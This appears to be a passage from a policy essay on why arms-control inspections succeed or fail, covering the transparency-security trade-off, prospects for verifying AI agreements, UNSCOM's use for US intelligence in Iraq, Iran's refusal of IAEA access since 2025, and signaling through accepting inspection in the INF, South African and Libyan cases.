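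Coe and Vaynman also study Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War and the INF Treaty, which the superpowers concluded only after narrowing what inspectors could see. The arms races in all the settings they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure indicates the cases' importance but doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They claim only that the trade-off explains a substantial portion of the failures to control arms. Because they chose the cases for variety, readers can't infer from them how often the trade-off blocks a deal elsewhere.

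### Why some technologies are harder to limit

Vaynman and Volpe extended the argument from particular negotiations to whole technologies. Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so having both uses cannot alone explain why states limit some technologies and not others. They focus on two characteristics.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on how much the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development, and deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, satellites and spies can detect less, so a deal has to rely more on inspectors.

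Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses spread furthest. When integration is high, each inspection gives away more information, because a visit to check one weapon may reveal others that share its parts, factory or base. The visit can also expose trade secrets and show how quickly civilian factories could switch to war production.

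| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Deals rely on outside monitoring or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft, tanks |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Deals need intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some of the technologies changed over time, so the test covers 29 episodes. By their own ratings, 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one moderately supported it and five were neutral.

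This is a broad test, but it depends on the pair's judgments about each technology and each negotiation. Some of the support is also weaker than it sounds. Motor vehicles count as strong evidence for the dead zone, but the entry records only that no agreement exists, and governments had obvious reasons not to limit cars and trucks. The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system, which shows that states can still sign a ban they cannot check.

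Nuclear technology shows why inspections can work even when civilian and military activities look almost identical. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed intrusive checks. But civilian nuclear sites are few and isolated, and an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets. They mentioned no wider military risk and saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

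Early satellites had few uses, and US intelligence could tell what most of them were for, so the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit had no verification provisions. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies depended on satellites for navigation and targeting. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which the United States called a civilian vehicle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about other American space systems.

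Worsening relations between the superpowers could also explain why the anti-satellite talks failed. But the same two governments signed another treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, while those talks were stalled. This comparison is better evidence for the theory than the count of episodes, because the governments and the political climate were nearly the same in both cases.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

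Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, so an inspector would need access to their inner workings. Because the same methods will run through much of the armed forces and the economy, even a limited inspection could reveal a great deal. They call the obstacles to controlling military AI "insurmountable" and suggest rules about behavior instead, which other states could check by watching what a country does. But nobody could respond to a violation until after the damage was done.

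AI was not one of their 24 technologies, so this forecast is an extrapolation. They counted only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, leaving out components and supporting technologies. They acknowledge that most of the excluded technologies would also be widely used and hard to tell apart, and that states often had little reason to limit them. The data are therefore weaker evidence about a technology like AI, which some governments may badly want to limit.

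The forecast also applies better to some agreements than others. Data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research that leave a notable physical footprint, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), and research needs relatively few chips. Inspectors enforcing a cap on very large training runs would at least know which buildings to watch. They would have far less to observe under a ban on certain research or on military uses of an existing model.

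Governments can also change how much a visit reveals. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security website, notes that the trade-off is worst where permitted and prohibited activities share a facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites. Separation would give inspectors fewer unrelated secrets to find, though it would not make a training run easier to recognize. Much of AI's integration depends on where people put the data centers, and those decisions get more expensive to reverse as they build more.

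### When the inspector has better tools

The discussion so far has considered different weapons but assumed the same inspection tools. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) examines how new monitoring technology affects the trade-off. More powerful tools catch more cheating, but they may also be better for spying.

She first considers unilateral monitoring, or what a state can see without the host's consent. Better unilateral monitoring makes agreements easier because the spying would happen anyway, so a treaty adds no risk from it. Inspections depend on demonstrable control, meaning that the two sides can limit what a tool collects and the host can confirm that the limits work. The last factor is concealment, which can increase the need for inspection by helping the host hide violations, or make inspection safer by helping it protect unrelated secrets. Most technologies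 that do one will also do the other.

The host can only partly control what a human inspector learns. It can decide where she goes and how long she stays, and can confiscate her notes, but it cannot stop her from turning her head or find out what she remembers. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution is easier to control. Old, familiar equipment has an advantage because both sides know what it can do.

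| Technology | Monitoring from outside | Demonstrable control | Hiding violations | Effect on agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Much better | Seldom an issue, since they stay outside the host's territory | Mixed | More likely |
| Drones | Much better, with limits | Worse | Mixed | More likely if used from outside, less likely if used in inspections |
| 3D printing | Mixed | Better | Easier | Mixed |
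| AI | Faster, but unreliable | Much worse | Easier | Less likely |

Vaynman is most optimistic about small satellites, which are cheap and numerous. Private companies sell many of their pictures, so a government that finds a violation can show its allies a commercial image without revealing what its own spy satellites can do. Drones see more detail, but a host country would have trouble confirming that they kept to the agreed route. The inspector could prove that they did by revealing how the drones navigate, but that would expose its own technology.

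A factory that 3D prints weapon parts works from digital files and records each step, so its owner could prove that it made only permitted parts by showing inspectors selected records. The same machines could also help a state secretly rebuild weapons it had agreed to disable.

AI has advantages as a monitoring tool. Intelligence agencies collect more pictures than their staff can examine, and AI could search them for mobile missiles or pick out small nuclear tests in earthquake data. Vaynman expects this to help with agreements that need no inspections, but she is pessimistic about agreements that need them.

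With ordinary inspections, a host has a fair idea of what it needs to hide. But if the inspector can use an AI system to combine every observation with satellite images and intercepted messages, a detail that looks harmless may help reveal something important. The host cannot tell which details would do this, so it may assume the worst and refuse access, even if the inspector is collecting nothing extra.

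To reassure the host, the inspector would have to explain its system. But the same algorithms may have other military uses, so the explanation could create a new weakness for the inspector. Even a willing inspector might be unable to explain a neural network, the type of program behind most modern AI, because even the engineers who build one cannot fully explain what it does. In terms of the earlier example, AI increases the leak the host expects from each visit, and that expectation is enough to prevent a deal.

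AI could also help cheats. Vaynman describes fake satellite images with invented roads and buildings, and small alterations to real objects that cause image-recognition software to misidentify them. A specialist at the Pentagon's research agency suggested in 2019 that an adversary might use such alterations to make a tank look like a delivery truck. Analysts can often expose a fake by comparing it with other images, but this takes time, and a few days may matter if the dispute is about troop movements or a weapons test. These examples involve software from around 2020, so her doubts about reliability are more dated than her point about control. That point doesn't depend on AI performing badly, because the host would have more to fear from a more capable system.

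Vaynman proposes that rivals build the inspection software together from the start, so that neither has to accept the other's description of it. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated this way on verification technology even when relations were tense. Her conclusion about AI may also prove too broad, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that AI could review a host's sensitive information without revealing it to the inspector, if AI's capabilities and safety develop favorably.

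## What happened when inspections served a stronger state's intelligence?

During the 1990s, the United States collected intelligence through UN arms inspections in Iraq while trying to overthrow the Iraqi government. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. Iran now cites a similar danger to justify keeping inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

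### What the UN inspectors found in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. It left the nuclear program to the IAEA and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the rest. The burden of proof was on Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association, a US research group. Iraq had to declare its programs in full, and the Council made lifting sanctions depend on Iraq's compliance. The Council was imposing terms on a defeated country, so Iraq had no right to inspect anyone in return.

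In its early declarations, Iraq admitted to only half of its capacity to make chemical weapons, left out some missiles and falsely denied having an offensive biological program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Long Road to Truth About Iraq’s Weapons*. UNSCOM nevertheless accounted for or dismantled 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq was known to have. By the time UNSCOM left in December 1998, it and the IAEA had dismantled most of Iraq's banned weapons capabilities, an achievement that the Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) credits to UNSCOM.

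UNSCOM's inspectors could not have succeeded in Iraq without intelligence. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) attributed their successes to leads such as satellite photographs and tips from defectors. Most of Iraq's biological weapons program came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. UNSCOM relied on governments for this intelligence, mainly the United States.

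### Eavesdropping through UNSCOM

By 1995, inspectors understood that the soldiers and spies who guarded Saddam also ran an elaborate system for hiding Iraq's weapons programs. UNSCOM and the United States began listening to their communications. In an operation code-named Shake the Tree, they timed inspections so they could watch and listen as the Iraqis moved what they were hiding.

UNSCOM did not control the intelligence it helped collect. In a September 1996 memo to the director of the CIA, Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who first led UNSCOM, complained that it had carried out three collection missions that year and had been "denied access to the data" (Gellman, 1999, *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*). According to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999), UNSCOM adopted an American eavesdropping system in March 1998 that only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians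 and New Zealanders could fully use. A former CIA official told Weiner that letting in the French, Chinese and Russians "would kill it".

The Americans ran a second operation, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons and research sites, eventually more than 300, and inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside to intercept the microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These links are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites because microwaves travel in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop. Most of the traffic was ordinary army business, and an inspector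 told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in an Iraqi corps's "troop rotation policy".

US officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control, but thought discovery unlikely and the stakes high enough to justify the risk. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the encrypted transmissions. Britain intercepted the agent's report and asked the Americans about it in May 1997, but got no explanation.

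### The bombing of December 1998

Iraq stopped inspections of its past weapons work in August 1998, and on October 31 it stopped UNSCOM's monitoring too, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Blocks UNSCOM Monitoring; Security Council Calls for Review*. In November it promised full cooperation. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, reported in December that Iraq had not kept this promise. The United States and Britain had ordered an attack in anticipation of his report, and they bombed Iraq from December 16 to 19. Butler insisted that he had not written the report to suit Washington.

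The official aim of Desert Fox was to weaken Iraq's weapons programs and its ability to threaten its neighbors. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), the defense analyst Arkin studied the list of 100 targets. Only 13 were weapons or missile facilities, while 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces and the barracks and offices of Saddam's guards. Arkin reported that the folders UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to attack them.

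The American commander allowed only targets that planners could identify with high certainty. They could identify many among the security services, but could not pinpoint any sites making chemical or biological weapons. In hindsight, a likely reason is that no such sites existed.

A further allegation, which Coe and Vaynman take from research by Gregory Koblentz, is that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with Iraqis plotting a coup. The evidence for these claims varies:

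| Claim | Main evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and UNSCOM jointly eavesdropped on Iraq's concealment effort | US confirmation in January 1999 | Documented |
| The United States withheld intercepted data from UNSCOM | Ekeus's 1996 memo | Documented |
| US agents hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays | Documents and unnamed US officials, reported by Gellman | Washington would neither confirm nor deny it, and Ekeus doubted it |
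| UNSCOM's files guided the 1998 bombing | The target list and interviews with officers and analysts, reported by Arkin | Reported, with circumstantial support |
| The CIA used inspections to contact coup plotters | Koblentz's research | Reported |

Ekeus doubted the story about the antennas because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and should have found anything unusual. Washington did admit to joint eavesdropping, which had already produced information unrelated to weapons. A senior official called this information "a kind of windfall", because the Iraqis obstructing UNSCOM also belonged to Saddam's inner circle.

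### Why Saddam kept obstructing the inspectors

Koblentz argues that Saddam obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s to protect his regime and his own life. He had good reason to worry, because the United States was supporting his domestic opponents, who had attempted uprisings, coups and assassinations. Inspectors wanted to search his palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he lived there. They also wanted access to the Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons programs and was in charge of his personal security. Coe and Vaynman recount that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites.

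Investigators after the war generally favored another explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran or enemies at home to believe he still had the weapons. The pattern of obstruction can't show which explanation is right, because a government hiding weapons, or pretending to, might have blocked the same buildings. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings are better evidence, because in them he and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The recordings show that the fear of inspections was more than an excuse for foreign audiences, though Saddam may also have wanted to deter Iran.

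American leaders mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, even though some intelligence analysts suggested Saddam might also be worried about his safety. The leaders' suspicion was reasonable given how much Iraq had hidden earlier. But each demand for more access made the inspections more dangerous to Saddam, and his refusals made Washington more suspicious.

### How both sides lost

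UNSCOM never returned after the bombing. The Security Council created a successor in December 1999 (Ritter 2000, *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*), but its inspectors did not reach Iraq until late 2002, a few months before the United States invaded. Their leader, Hans Blix, could not rule out spies on the new team and said he would remove any he found.

By 2002, US intelligence had concluded that Iraq was still pursuing the banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that this judgment rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was so good at hiding things that analysts were not surprised to find little direct evidence. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programs by 1996. It also found that Iraq planned to resume the programs once sanctions ended.

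Iraq therefore endured sanctions, bombing and an invasion over weapons it did not have. The sanctions alone had cost it perhaps $150 billion in oil revenue by early 1999. Saddam lost power, and the United States fought a costly war. Both governments would have been better off if Iraq had let inspectors confirm that it had disarmed and the United States had left the regime alone.

Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not threatened the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them and the war would have been avoided. The claim about Iraq's refusal is easier to accept than the claim about the war. Inspections were so dangerous to the regime because Washington wanted Saddam gone, and it might have kept pursuing that aim even after confirming that Iraq was disarmed. Iraq also planned to restart its weapons programs, so one clean inspection would not have been enough. A deal would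 have needed intrusive monitoring for as long as Iraq kept its ambitions, and an American promise, credible to Saddam, not to exploit what the monitors saw.

### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging the three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, Iran has not let the IAEA back into any of the bombed nuclear facilities. In the quarter before the agency's November 2026 board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

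The agency estimated that on June 13, 2025, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent needed for a bomb. It can no longer confirm how much of this uranium remains or where it is. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use. In September 2026, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

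Iran told the board in November that the only purpose of demanding immediate inspections of the bombed sites was "to gather intelligence for a renewed attack". According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026), it also argued that the inspectors' findings could reach the United States, which sits on the board. It cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program as another reason for suspicion.

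These arguments show that the United States wants the information and might have a way to get it, but not that agency data guided the 2025 strikes. The attackers did not need a leak to locate the main plants, because inspectors had openly visited them for years, though details of the layout could still have been useful.

In one case, the evidence points away from a leak. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers hit. But the agency says it still does not know the plant's exact location. If so, it could not have passed that location on.

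The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that access was "Iran's legal obligation". He has also said there is no technical reason inspectors can't return. In its November report, the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" and suggested that Iran restore access gradually. These replies address Iran's obligations to the agency, but not Iran's fear that inspections would help an attacker.

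Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access either. A new war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reports that it included strikes on nuclear facilities, while Reuters says there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025. In June, the two countries signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Grossi expected inspections to follow, but Iran said they would have to wait for a final deal, according to Scripps News' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). By late November the talks were deadlocked. In December, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's Leader had not authorized talks, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

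### Would the stronger side have attacked anyway?

The United States was hostile to Iraq even when there were no inspectors there. It bombed the country in 1991, before inspections began, and invaded in 2003 after a gap of almost four years without inspectors. Gellman (1998) reported in *U.S. Fought Surprise Inspections* that the Clinton administration was secretly urging UNSCOM in the summer of 1998 not to carry out surprise inspections, to avoid a crisis. That would be odd if the administration had valued the inspections mainly as cover for spying.

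Inspections affected what the United States could hit. In 1991 it struck two installations connected with Saddam's protection. By Arkin's count, such installations made up a fifth of the targets in 1998, and some of the leadership sites had been unknown eight years earlier. Other intelligence probably contributed too, so not all of the difference can be attributed to UNSCOM. The added precision achieved little. Saddam stayed in power, and workers with bulldozers were at the bombed sites by the following Monday.

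Inspections did far more than bombing to disarm Iraq. The 1991 air campaign lasted 43 days, but UNSCOM's teams still had years of work locating and dismantling the weapons and equipment it had missed. Sanctions deserve some of the credit because they gave Iraq a reason to cooperate. In Iran, the IAEA's June 2025 estimate is still the reference point for the missing uranium, and the size of the American reward suggests that US intelligence has not filled the gap.

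Shutting out inspectors did not protect either government from attack, and it took away each one's most credible way to show that an accusation was false. Inspections can still be dangerous for a government whose enemy has already decided to attack, because they may make the attack more effective.

### What made the leaks dangerous

Iraq's secrets were valuable to the United States because it could bomb a building that inspectors had identified. Iraq had no comparable way to retaliate and no inspectors in America. A US spokesman called Iraq "a unique case" because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. Reciprocal inspections offer some protection, since a government that abuses them can expect its rival to do the same. But voluntary arrangements are not always reciprocal. Iran joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily and still has no right to inspect the countries that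 bombed it.

UNSCOM also depended too heavily on governments to guarantee how they used its access. Ekeus had stopped American team leaders from reporting directly to Washington in 1991, but he could not supervise an operation that nobody had told him about. An international inspectorate can remove the transparency-security trade-off only if it can control its own staff, equipment and data.

In Iraq, even honest inspectors would have learned things that threatened Saddam, because the people hiding the weapons were also his bodyguards. The problem is harder to avoid in Iran, because inspectors need to find out where the enriched uranium is, and an attacker would want to know the same thing. Keeping inspectors away from unrelated secrets would not help. Tehran's insistence on a final deal before inspections is consistent with a fear of helping an attacker, but it would also suit a government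 that was hiding the material to build a bomb.

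## Does accepting or refusing inspection show what a state intends?

A government may refuse inspectors, as Iran has, because it is afraid or because it is cheating. A rival's ability to tell which depends on how much inspection would harm a fearful government and how much it would harm a cheating one.

A costly signal shows a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would find it too burdensome to send. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilize troops, or tie their hands by arranging to be punished later, usually by voters, if they break their word. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledges that this logic does not seem to work in every real case.

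Admitting inspectors involves both signaling and commitment, although Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that scholars usually treat them as alternatives. The host can't take back the secrets inspectors see, and any later cheating becomes riskier.

### What inspection costs each kind of state

Suppose that a state gains 5 from being trusted and loses 2 when inspection exposes its secrets. A peaceful state therefore gains 3 by accepting inspection. An arming state also has a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing another 10, so accepting would leave it 2 worse off on average. Only the peaceful state accepts, so a rival can infer a state's intentions from its answer.

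| Situation | Cost to a peaceful state | Cost to an arming state | Who would accept to gain trust worth 5 | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 7 | Only the peaceful state | Which kind of state it faces |
| Inspection exposes secrets worth 6 | 6 | 11 | Neither | Nothing |
| Inspectors catch only 20% of cheats | 2 | 4 | Both | Nothing |

In the second situation, a state with nothing illegal to hide refuses inspection because it would expose too much other information, as Saddam Hussein may have done in Iraq. In the third, a state that is arming can safely let inspectors in. A rival that realizes this has no reason to trust a state just because it accepts inspection. Likewise, there is no reason to trust an AI company just because it admits outside evaluators.

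Acceptance can also be much more informative than refusal. Suppose half of 100 states are peaceful, and ten of the peaceful ones accept inspection while the other 90 states refuse. Every state that accepts is peaceful, but so are 40 of the 90 that refuse. Refusal therefore lowers the chance that a state is peaceful only slightly, from 50 to 44 percent.

### Building trust in steps

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. He developed the idea in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In his model, two states interact twice, each time choosing whether to cooperate or defect. A peaceful state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner, while a hostile state prefers the reverse.

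The stakes in the first round need to be high enough to discourage a hostile state from cooperating just to exploit its partner later, but low enough that a peaceful state will take the risk.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the model with these payoffs:

| Outcome for a state | If it is peaceful | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
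| It exploits a cooperative partner | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Its partner exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Let *t* be the chance, as each state sees it, that the other is peaceful, and let α be the first round's stakes as a multiple of the second's. When *t* is below one half, first-round cooperation reliably separates peaceful states from hostile ones if

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

If each state puts the chance that the other is peaceful at one in three, the first round's stakes can be anywhere from two-thirds of the second's to twice as large. If each puts it at one in ten, the first round's stakes have to be between a fifth and a quarter of the second's. Kydd is right that some suitable first step always exists, but very distrustful states would have trouble finding it.

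Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. When the first round's stakes were a fifth of the second's, peaceful players accounted for less than 60 percent of first-round cooperation. When the first round's stakes were twice the second's, the share was nearly 85 percent. Costlier signals were therefore more credible, as Kydd predicted. But when players started with a one in three chance of facing a peaceful partner, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students may behave differently from governments, but they had the advantage of knowing each other's possible payoffs, which governments have to guess.

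### When silence counts as bad news

A state that can prove it is unarmed might seem to have no good reason to stay silent. This argument comes from economic work on selling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, examined sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that anything the seller withholds is unfavorable.

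The same reasoning applies to five states that secretly hold 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 banned missiles. If all refuse inspection, a rival assumes that each has the average, 2. The states with 0 and 1 would look better if they accepted inspection, so they do. The average among the states still refusing is now 3, so the state with 2 accepts as well. That raises the average to 3.5, and the state with 3 follows. Only the state with 4 still refuses, so everyone knows it has 4. Economists call this process unraveling.

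Unraveling can stop if proof brings its own harm. Suppose opening up is as bad for a state as having its rival overestimate its arsenal by three missiles. Even a state with no missiles then stays silent, since opening up would lower the rival's estimate by only two. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, explains that silence is also ambiguous if the silent side may have no evidence to offer. Arms control often involves both problems, since inspection exposes other secrets and a state can't fully prove that it has hidden nothing.

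People don't always draw the right conclusion from silence, even when the silent party could easily prove its case. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, but the receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. American leaders made the opposite mistake with Iraq and were too suspicious of its silence.

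### Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

For decades the Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection. In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, it refused a US proposal for inspections anywhere at any time. Mikhail Gorbachev reversed the policy in steps after taking power in 1985. In 1986 he accepted inspections of conventional military activities at a conference in Stockholm, over the objections of the general staff, the defense ministry and the KGB. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) reports that the chief of the general staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of treason. In June 1987, Gorbachev agreed to inspections of places that made and stored intermediate-range missiles.

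The treaty he signed that December banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors could also live beside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for up to 13 years.

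These terms were a fairly strong signal of intent. A government planning to threaten Western Europe would have lost the weapons best suited to doing so, and resident inspectors would have made replacements harder to build. The sequence also resembles Kydd's model, since Gorbachev accepted less sensitive inspections at Stockholm before accepting them at missile plants.

How much Gorbachev's acceptance of inspection revealed about Soviet aims depends partly on why he accepted. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection had come to seem less dangerous. Soviet political leaders had decided that the military was mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The Americans had also narrowed their demands and devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. These changes did not necessarily make acceptance less informative,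 because they reduced the risk to a peaceful state, like the one in the earlier example, while leaving a cheater with much to fear.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev accepted inspection because he had come to trust Ronald Reagan. If so, his decision also revealed what he thought of the US government. They rely partly on later memoirs, and some records from the time suggest less trust. In April 1987, two months before the concession on missile plants, Gorbachev complained that the American position amounted to "extortion". Soviet economic weakness also pushed him toward a deal, though Wheeler and colleagues doubt that his main rivals for the leadership would have responded to it the same way.

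Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal for inspections anywhere at any time, because Soviet inspectors would learn too much. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections. These officials were protecting stealth technology and other secrets, not hiding banned missiles.

Some Western observers were slower than others to trust Moscow. In Reagan's first term, many officials assumed that the Soviet Union was cheating even without direct evidence, and they interpreted apparent compliance as a disguise. No signal can reassure an observer who thinks this way. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* describes the general problem that distrust leads policymakers to dismiss cooperative offers. Reagan himself came to regard Gorbachev almost as a friend. But in January 1989, more than a year after the treaty,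 President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, still suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western alliance. Kydd's 2005 book attributes the growth of Western trust to a series of Soviet actions, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan, large troop cuts and the decision to let Eastern Europe go.

A signal also reveals only the intentions of the government that sends it, so Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections could not have shown what Moscow would do a generation later. The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, a violation recounted in New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty’s Two Ghosts*, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

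### South Africa opens its records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s. At first it planned neither to confirm nor deny having them. If the country came under serious threat, the government would privately tell Western powers about the bombs, and as a last resort it would announce them or test one. It dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but did not mention them publicly. Inspectors began checking its stock of enriched uranium while outsiders speculated that it had hidden some.

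In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's nuclear weapons program and gave the IAEA access to its sites, staff and surviving records. The government had already destroyed most of the weapon designs. But inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to calculate how much bomb-grade uranium it could have produced, and the result was consistent with the amount the government had declared.

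The disclosure argument worked in South Africa's case. Silence had caused suspicion, and South Africa had good evidence to offer. The government also had little to lose by opening up, because the bombs were gone, Cuban troops had left nearby Angola and the country wanted to end its isolation. A government still hiding a bomb would have taken a much greater risk by giving inspectors the same access. The decision was therefore good evidence that South Africa had disarmed, but weaker evidence of its reasons. De Klerk's government was also negotiating the end of white rule and may not have wanted its successor to inherit the bomb.

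### Libya's bargain and its aftermath

In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. Early the next year, the United States shipped nuclear equipment and weapon design documents out of the country. Letting a rival remove equipment signals intent more strongly than letting it inspect, because the state can't then resume work just by expelling inspectors.

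However, Gaddafi had not declared all of Libya's chemical weapons. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities reported the undeclared weapons, and international inspectors confirmed the find in early 2012. For years, he had enjoyed the benefits of disarming while keeping part of his arsenal.

A government may accept inspection as cover, opening the sites it has declared because it expects inspectors to miss what it is hiding elsewhere. The visits then make it look more trustworthy than it is. Yoder and Haynes explain that offensive realism, a pessimistic school of thought, expects hostile states to behave well whenever cheating is difficult and to wait for a better opportunity. Acceptance is better evidence of what a state intends when inspectors can also go to places the government did not choose.

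Gaddafi's fate gave other governments a reason to refuse a similar bargain. In 2011, NATO bombed Libya during an uprising against him, and rebels captured and killed him. That year, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to leave the country open to attack. Libya had been far from a working nuclear bomb in 2003, so keeping the program might not have saved him. But a government that fears the same end will see disarmament as more dangerous. In the earlier example, if this fear makes accepting 4 units worse, even a peaceful state refuses. A refusal to disarm may therefore be weaker evidence of aggressive plans than it was before 2011.

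### Why a weak state may keep its rival guessing

Proof that a weak state is unarmed can invite an attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have advanced weapons and a big power deciding whether to attack it. The model assumes that inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little.

The big power may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove will not attack even an unarmed state, a hawk attacks whether or not the small power is armed, and an opportunist attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. Suppose the chances are 40 percent dove, 20 percent hawk and 40 percent opportunist. If attacked, the small power loses 10 if it is unarmed and 7 if it can fight back. Suppose also that, without inspections, half of the opportunists are too unsure to attack.

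| | Chance of attack if unarmed | Chance of attack if armed | Expected saving from having weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reveal the truth | 60% | 20% | 4.6 |
| No inspections | 40% | 40% | 1.2 |

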